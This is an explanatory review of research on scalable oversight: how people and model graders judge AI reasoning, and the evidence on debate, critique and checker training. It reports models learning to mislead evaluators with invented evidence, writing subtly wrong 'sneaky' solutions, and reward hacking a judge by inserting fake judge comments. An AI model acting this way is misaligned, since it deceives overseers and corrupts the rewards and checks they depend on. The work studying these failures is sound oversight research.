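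- **Programming.** A model wrote a program to solve a difficult problem. Students with experience in Python had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct, and could run it on test cases of their own.

For the reading questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from different models. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for the problem. This imitated the evaluators, who had relied on a few simple tests in a pilot study. The reward matched an evaluator's verdicts nearly as closely as another evaluator did, with a correlation of 0.59 compared with 0.63.

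Training barely changed how often the models were right, but it greatly affected the evaluators. The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers they accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading, judgments of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
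| Reading, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming, simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

In the first row, evaluators ended up wrong 58.5% of the time on questions with two possible answers, which is worse than random guessing. A developer who looked only at their approval would have concluded that the model had improved.

The evaluators kept trying after the model was trained. They used the full three minutes on the reading questions both before and after its training, and spent slightly longer on the programs it wrote afterward. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the task and reward, so the result didn't come from a few gullible people.

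The trained models' errors were harder to catch. Before training, a model might begin by defending one answer and end by defending the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent, and the evidence it made up was more convincing. In one case, a trained model supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with invented statistics, and the evaluator cited them as a reason to agree.

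After training, the programming model wrote more tangled code, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, which its wrong programs often passed. In one pair of wrong programs, the one the model wrote after training passed all the evaluator's tests but only 27% of the full set, compared with 58% for the one it wrote before training.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with the true answers as the reward. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This is good evidence that the imperfect reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused the problem.

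The short time limits probably made the effect larger. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,800 words, so reading one in three minutes would require several times the normal reading speed. Evaluators had to rely heavily on the model's argument because they couldn't check most of the text. The models were also small and are now old, and the programming reward was unusually easy to exploit. The experiment shows that ordinary feedback can teach a model to mislead hurried readers, but its percentages are weak evidence about current models or readers with more time.

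### Training against a checker

Rewarding a model only for correct answers doesn't guarantee that people can check its reasoning. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained an OpenAI model on school mathematics this way. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer as it solved each problem in several ways, and many eventually became unintelligible. As training went on, people given 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

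The researchers then tried to keep the solutions easy to check by training the model against a much smaller one. Each round had two stages:

1. The small model, or checker, learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. The large model learned to play two roles. In the helpful role it tried to write correct solutions that the checker would accept, and in the sneaky role it tried to write wrong ones that the checker would accept.

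In the next round, a new checker trained on a mixture that included solutions from the earlier rounds, so it had to learn to catch the tricks that had worked before. The reward that produced the most legible solutions was

$$R = \begin{cases} V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and the solution fits the role} \\ -V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and the solution does not fit the role} \\ -1 & \text{if } V' \le 0 \end{cases}$$

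$V'$ is the checker's score for a solution minus its average score for a batch of solutions to the same problem in the same role. A correct solution fits the helpful role, and a wrong one fits the sneaky role. If a helpful solution scores 0.8 above average, its reward is 0.8 if it's right and -0.8 if it's wrong. Among wrong solutions that score above average, more convincing ones bring the helpful writer a larger penalty. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, a wrong answer could earn as much reward as a right one if the reward model found it equally convincing.

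Over the rounds, the helpful solutions became more accurate, and people judged them faster and more correctly. By the end, though, they were only about as easy to judge as the original model's solutions. The model became much more accurate than it was at first, but remained less accurate than the version trained only for right answers, a shortfall that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax".

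No human judged the solutions during training, so it's encouraging that people benefited. A small model seems to have been a reasonable stand-in for a hurried reader. But training was unstable when the checker was trained with 10,000 times less computing power than the writer. When the two were trained with equal computing power, the writer's solutions were accurate but hard for people to judge.

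The researchers also tested a writer whose only goal was to convince the checker. When the checker was 1,000 times smaller than the writer, the writer could learn to fool it in the early rounds, and fewer than 20% of the writer's answers were then right. A checker ten times larger resisted every attack after the initial round for as long as the researchers kept trying. Even a good checker may therefore fail if a writer trains against it for longer.

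The model also got better at the sneaky role. Its early sneaky solutions contained several obvious mistakes, but later ones were mostly sound with one subtle error, such as a wrong translation of the problem into an equation. In a pilot study that the researchers say had design flaws, people caught fewer of these errors as training went on. The same model played both the helpful and sneaky roles under different instructions, so a model that can write clearly for its readers may also be good at misleading them.

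This method depends on problems with known answers, because the reward must differ between a convincing right solution and a convincing wrong one. School mathematics has many such problems. Forecasts can't be checked until the outcomes are known, and essays and research proposals have no answer key.

Kirchner and colleagues suggest that developers could avoid the trade-off between accuracy and clarity by letting a model reason in any way and then write a separate proof for the reader. That might work well in mathematics, where a valid proof is enough however the model found it. But for a forecast or a recommendation, the reader would get an account written after the decision, which might leave out what led to it.

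## Choosing and testing graders of model reasoning

An overseer acting on a model's rationale may be an engineer deciding whether to accept an agent's code, or another model scoring answers during training. Neither usually has an answer key, so someone has to choose a grader and test how far to trust it. A grader that can flag work for a second look may still be unable to choose between two good pieces of work, and it may do harm as a training reward. Several measures make graders more dependable, though some have little direct evidence. Debate between models has helped human judges, but its effect on model judges ranges from clear gains to clear losses.

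### Three uses of a grade

Screening means finding poor work to reject or check again. It is the least demanding use of a grader, because pattern scores and human reviewers have mostly been better at spotting weak work than at ranking good work. The overseer needs to know how much of the poor work the grader flags, how much sound work it flags by mistake, and how common poor work is.

Ranking good work, such as choosing among five sound research plans, is harder. The two NeurIPS 2021 committees agreed on only three of the papers they picked out for special attention. But a wrong choice usually does less harm here, since the second-best plan may be nearly as good as the best. An overseer whose grader can't separate the top plans might do better to run a small pilot of each than to collect more grades.

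A grader has to be most reliable when it supplies a training reward, because training makes any answers it wrongly passes more common. The overseer therefore needs to know how well the grader will judge answers from a model that has learned to write for it, and testing the grader on today's answers can't show this. It also matters which kind of error the grader makes. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) points out that passing a wrong answer teaches a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while failing a right one only withholds a reward.

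### How many flags are right

Suppose a model writes 1,000 explanations and 100 of them omit a key step. At the rates in Park and colleagues' experiment, a reader would flag 39 of those 100 and about 140 of the other 900 (15.5%). Only 22% of the 179 flags would be correct. The 821 unflagged explanations would include 61 with a missing step, so discarding the flagged ones would lower the error rate only from 10% to 7.4%.

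The flags still save some work. An expert who rereads the 179 flagged explanations and misses nothing will find 39 omissions, compared with about 18 in 179 explanations picked at random.

The share of flags that are right depends heavily on how common the fault is, and also on how the overseer uses a second reader. This table assumes that the two readers make mistakes independently.

| Explanations that omit a step | One reader | Both of two readers flag it | Either of two readers flags it |
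| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 in 1,000 | 5% | 11% | 4% |
| 100 in 1,000 | 22% | 41% | 20% |
| 300 in 1,000 | 52% | 73% | 48% |

With 100 omissions, requiring both flags nearly doubles the share of alarms that are correct, but catches only 15 omissions. Acting on either flag catches 63 but also raises 257 false alarms.

Real readers tend to miss the same things. Suppose each reader flags 78% of the more obvious half of the omissions and none of the other half. Each reader's overall rate is still 39%, but two readers together catch only 48 of 100 omissions, and adding more readers can't raise the total above 50. A second check adds more if it works differently, for instance by requiring the second reader to list the unstated premises.

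### Separate scores for named features

A grader can score named features, such as the use of sources, and a formula can then combine the scores. The formula applies the same weights every time, and the overseer can see which feature lowered a mark. It's less clear that this makes the marks more accurate. In the ACE data, GPT-4o's combined pattern scores predicted single forecasts better than human ratings did, but GPT-4o saw the probabilities and the human raters didn't. In the later experiment, its scores did slightly worse than the human ratings.

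Cao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*, applied a similar idea to writing forecasts. Their system derives a base probability $p_0$ from a quantitative model, such as one of how much a share price usually moves. It then gives each further piece of evidence a multiplier, above 1 if the evidence favours "yes" and below 1 if it favours "no", and combines them:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{p_0}{1-p_0} \times m_1 \times m_2 \times \cdots \times m_n$$

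A base probability of 20% means odds of 0.25. Two pieces of evidence with multipliers of 2 and 1.5 raise the odds to 0.75, or a probability of 43%. A reviewer who notices that both pieces come from the same news story can drop the second multiplier, which lowers the forecast to 33%. A reader of an ordinary narrative forecast can't make that correction, because the narrative doesn't show how much each consideration changed the forecast.

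With GPT-5.4, the system lowered the Brier score from 0.134 to 0.123 on questions from the prediction market Polymarket, and from 0.103 to 0.087 on questions from Kalshi, another prediction market. It also beat the probabilities implied by both markets' prices, though two other models did not beat Kalshi's. These results are for writing forecasts rather than grading them, and part of the gain may come from looking up better data. A model also still chooses the multipliers, so a clear calculation can rest on badly chosen numbers.

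### Hiding the verdict or the author

Readers report more faults in reasoning when they disagree with its conclusion, so it seems sensible to hide the conclusion until they have graded the reasoning. There is little direct evidence that this helps. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested a milder measure. They had 192 people question an older OpenAI model about law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language. Participants knew that the model was usually right and could ask for its answer at any time. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers.

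Reading both sides made people less swayed by the model's answer. On average, they multiplied the odds they gave that answer by about 3, compared with 5 for the other group. They were right more often when the model was wrong, but their overall accuracy was not clearly better (73% against 69%), and their probabilities had worse Brier scores. In a second study, people who researched the model's answers online became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

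Hiding the verdict also prevents the grader from judging whether a forecast fits its argument. To address this, the grader can record a mark for the reasoning before seeing the verdict, then mark the fit separately.

Hiding the author's identity takes little effort, but the gains may be small. It made no clear difference to how many planted errors the *BMJ*'s reviewers found. Choosing a model grader from another developer is probably a better precaution.

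### Length limits

An overseer can limit the length of rationales in advance or adjust marks for length afterwards. Adjustment requires enough marks to estimate how much length affects them, and it can penalise a rationale that is long because it contains more evidence.

Word limits on critiques have worked in at least one training experiment. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model to criticise mathematical solutions and rewarded it for persuading a weaker model, the judge, that the solutions were wrong. Without a limit, the critiques grew much longer and persuaded the judge almost every time. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this. The researchers warn that such short critiques may leave too little room to explain subtle errors, where a judge most needs help.

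### Reference solutions and sources

Most of the stronger models grade proofs better when they have a reference solution. Graders without one are also easier to exploit. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) finds that optimising answers against such graders makes the answers more persuasive but not more correct. The same happened without any training, when the grader chose among several attempts at programming and competition mathematics problems.

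Zhou also gives a limit on how much a grader can overstate a model's success, which is 1 minus the model's accuracy. If a model is right 90% of the time, a grader that passes everything overstates its success by 10 percentage points. The overstatement can be larger on hard tasks, up to 70 points if the model is right 30% of the time.

When the evidence is in a document, the grader should usually read the document. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) gave model judges questions about articles. Every judge, including the weakest, did best when it read the article instead of relying on stronger models' arguments about it.

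People checking a long chain of thought need more than a source document, because they lose track of which step depends on which. Chen and colleagues concluded from case studies and interviews with 16 users that their step-checking system helped people find wrong steps and trace their causes. That is encouraging, but interviews can't measure how many more errors people would catch with the system in ordinary work.

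### Track records and questioning

Past accuracy was the best predictor of how well a forecaster did over a season, and an overseer can likewise track a model's accuracy wherever outcomes become known. Each kind of task needs its own record, which may not apply to the next version of the model. The record also can't show which particular answer is wrong, so overseers are tempted to question the model.

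In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) found that people who questioned an unreliable model did better than either the model or people alone. But Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, people who went beyond one exchange with the model were less likely to be right. Participants may have done well by trusting themselves when they knew the answer and the model when they didn't. That strategy stops working once the model knows nearly everything the person knows.

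In their own experiment, the model's first answers were right 75% of the time and the people who questioned it were right 71% of the time, so the questioners would have done better to accept every answer. They reached the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's first answer was wrong. In 40 of those 72, they had caught the model contradicting itself or pieced the answer together from its replies. But the overall figures imply that they also abandoned about 100 of its 576 right answers. Any grader should have to do better than accepting every answer without reading the rationale.

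### Planted errors

An overseer can measure a grader's detection rate by planting faults in sound rationales, as the *BMJ* and Park and colleagues did. The results are useful only when reported separately for each type of fault. If a grader catches most contradictions but few missing steps, its average detection rate depends on how many of each the overseer planted.

The test also needs plenty of clean rationales. With 100 of them, a measured false-alarm rate of 15.5% has a margin of error of about 7 points either way. In the earlier example, 34% of flags would be right at the low end of that range and 16% at the high end. If faults are rare in real use, the overseer should include more clean rationales than flawed ones in the test.

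Testers can plant persuasive tricks as well as errors. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had models argue over detective puzzles, with one side accusing the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. They rewrote one side's speeches to add jargon, fallacies, length or heavy repetition of its early points. They rewrote the correct side in some debates and the wrong side in others, to separate the effect of the trick from the effect of being right.

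Across 369 judges, the tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them. Extra length had the largest estimated effect, at 11.1 points, but none of the four tricks was statistically significant on its own. The researchers had kept only rewrites that swayed at least one of six model judges, so the 8.6 points does not measure the effect of typical padding. That selection is reasonable in a test for weaknesses, which should look for the worst cases.

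Planted faults may be easier or harder to find than the ones models make naturally. An overseer can check this by having experts mark a small sample of real output.

### Checks kept out of training

The 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues shows why some checks should never become rewards. In its simplest version, a model solved competition-style mathematics problems, and its main reward was a weaker judge's verdict. The researchers used the correct answers only for measurement.

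The judge's approval kept rising, while the model's accuracy peaked and then fell. The model had learned to insert fake comments from the judge. About 90% of its solutions contained them by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's analyses shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Without the answer key, the developers would have seen only a rising reward.

Two plausible fixes made things worse. When the judge compared two solutions instead of grading one, the model learned to exploit the judge faster. When the model had to write in short numbered steps, its accuracy peaked lower and fell quickly. A format that makes reasoning easier for a person to check isn't necessarily a good training target.

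Where no answer key exists, the separate check could be a sample of expert marks or a grader from another developer. The check will lose some of its value if the model's developer keeps choosing the version that scores best on it, because this also optimises the model for the check.

### Debate

A fixed rationale contains only what its writer chose to include. In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed having two models argue against each other in front of a judge, in the hope that a lie is harder to defend than to refute. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested a version of this with questions about short stories:

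1. Two copies of a model read the story, and the researchers assign each a different answer to defend.
2. For three rounds, both write arguments of up to 150 words, having seen only the earlier rounds.
3. A program marks which of their quotations really appear in the story.
4. A judge who hasn't read the story chooses an answer.

They compared this with consultancy, in which a single model defends one answer, right half of the time, and the judge can question it.

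| Judge | Question only | Consultancy | Debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Models | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Letting human judges ask questions during the debate didn't help. When the researchers selected for more persuasive arguments, judges became more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancy. This suggests that persuasiveness can help the judge when the debater has an opponent. But the judges couldn't see the story, so much of the benefit may have come from the verified quotations. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without those quotations, a debater with the wrong answer could invent another story.

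The 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues covered nine tasks, including mathematics and logic tasks where the judge had the same information as the debaters. Debate beat consultancy on every type of task, but consultancy is a weak baseline because half of the consultants defend a wrong answer. Debate gave little or no benefit over letting the judge answer alone unless the judge lacked information that the debaters had, and the weakest judge did better alone.

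When models in the study argued for the answer they would have chosen themselves, judges in consultancy were about equally convinced whether the model was right or wrong. Judges in debate were much better at noticing wrong answers but somewhat worse at accepting right ones.

### Debate with newer judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on 507 people, about half of whom started with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised people's accuracy from 41% to 58%, while consultancy left it at about 50%.

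The title slightly overstates the result for humans. If a debate only confused people into guessing, their accuracy would still rise from 41% to 50%. With about a hundred people per condition, the 58% after debate isn't clearly better than guessing, or than the 49% after consultancy. Combining separate votes worked better, raising group accuracy from 43% to 63%. Discussion among the judges after a debate added nothing, so an overseer with several human graders should probably collect their marks separately.

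Model judges varied much more. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but a small Gemma model's accuracy fell from 72% to 48%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, which may be due to chance. Carro and colleagues also tried panels of model judges and found that seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 were no more accurate than three. Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels of different models from 58% to 64%, but it didn't help panels made up of copies. This fits the screening example, where extra readers with the same blind spots added little.

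Elasky and colleagues offer an explanation for such mixed results. In their version of debate, one model writes a program or solves a logic puzzle, a critic says whether it agrees, and a weaker judge decides whether the answer is right. Debate improved the judge's verdicts in three of the five model pairs they tried, by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. The other two pairs showed no benefit.

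In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic wrote. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's claims instead of testing them. One judge did its own checking in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. We can't tell whether the critic's ability or the judge's checking matters more, because there were only five pairs and the two were either both present or both absent.

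A single critique gave almost all of the benefit, and further rounds of argument changed few verdicts. A second model arguing for the same answer did not help as much as a critic. For a one-off verdict, an overseer can therefore start with just an answer, one independent critique and a judge.

### When the grader is weaker than the writer

A weaker grader often can't solve the problem itself, so it depends more on what stronger models show it. Debate should help if true claims are easier to defend than false ones, but this advantage may be shrinking. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that arguing for the truth helped models less than it helped human persuaders. That may be because models were more persuasive in general, but the smaller advantage would still make debate less useful to a weak grader.

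The results of Elasky and colleagues suggest running two tests on problems with known answers before relying on a critic. The first is whether the critic is better than the grader at spotting wrong answers. The second is whether the grader checks the critic's claims, since a strong critic is of little use to a grader that just repeats its opinion.

Very weak graders may do better with cooperation than with debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models work through their disagreement step by step, and the judge checks the agreed result. Compared with debate, this improved the weakest judges' accuracy by 6.3% on average but made two stronger groups of judges slightly worse. The figures come from one pair of models. The two models may also agree on the same mistake, in which case neither would point it out to the judge.

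Training with debate made the weaker judge harder to exploit in the 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues. One model learned to play both the solver and the critic, and the critic received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. Peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% when the judge saw only the solution and 77.3% when training used the answer key. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak instead of collapsing, so the developers wouldn't have needed an answer key to know when to stop training.

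They then weakened the judge further by removing its chain of thought and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. This made it easier to exploit, but letting the solver reply to the critique restored most of the lost accuracy. A reply may therefore be worth including in training, even though it did not improve one-off verdicts in Elasky and colleagues' tests.

The arguments were often bad. With the weakened judge, the critic regularly invented quotations from the solution or falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem, and the judge was easily swayed. A program like the one in Khan and colleagues' experiment could catch the invented quotations, but someone would still have to check the other accusations. That is harder outside mathematics, where a weak grader may have no calculation to redo. The researchers have also not yet shown that debate training works outside mathematics.
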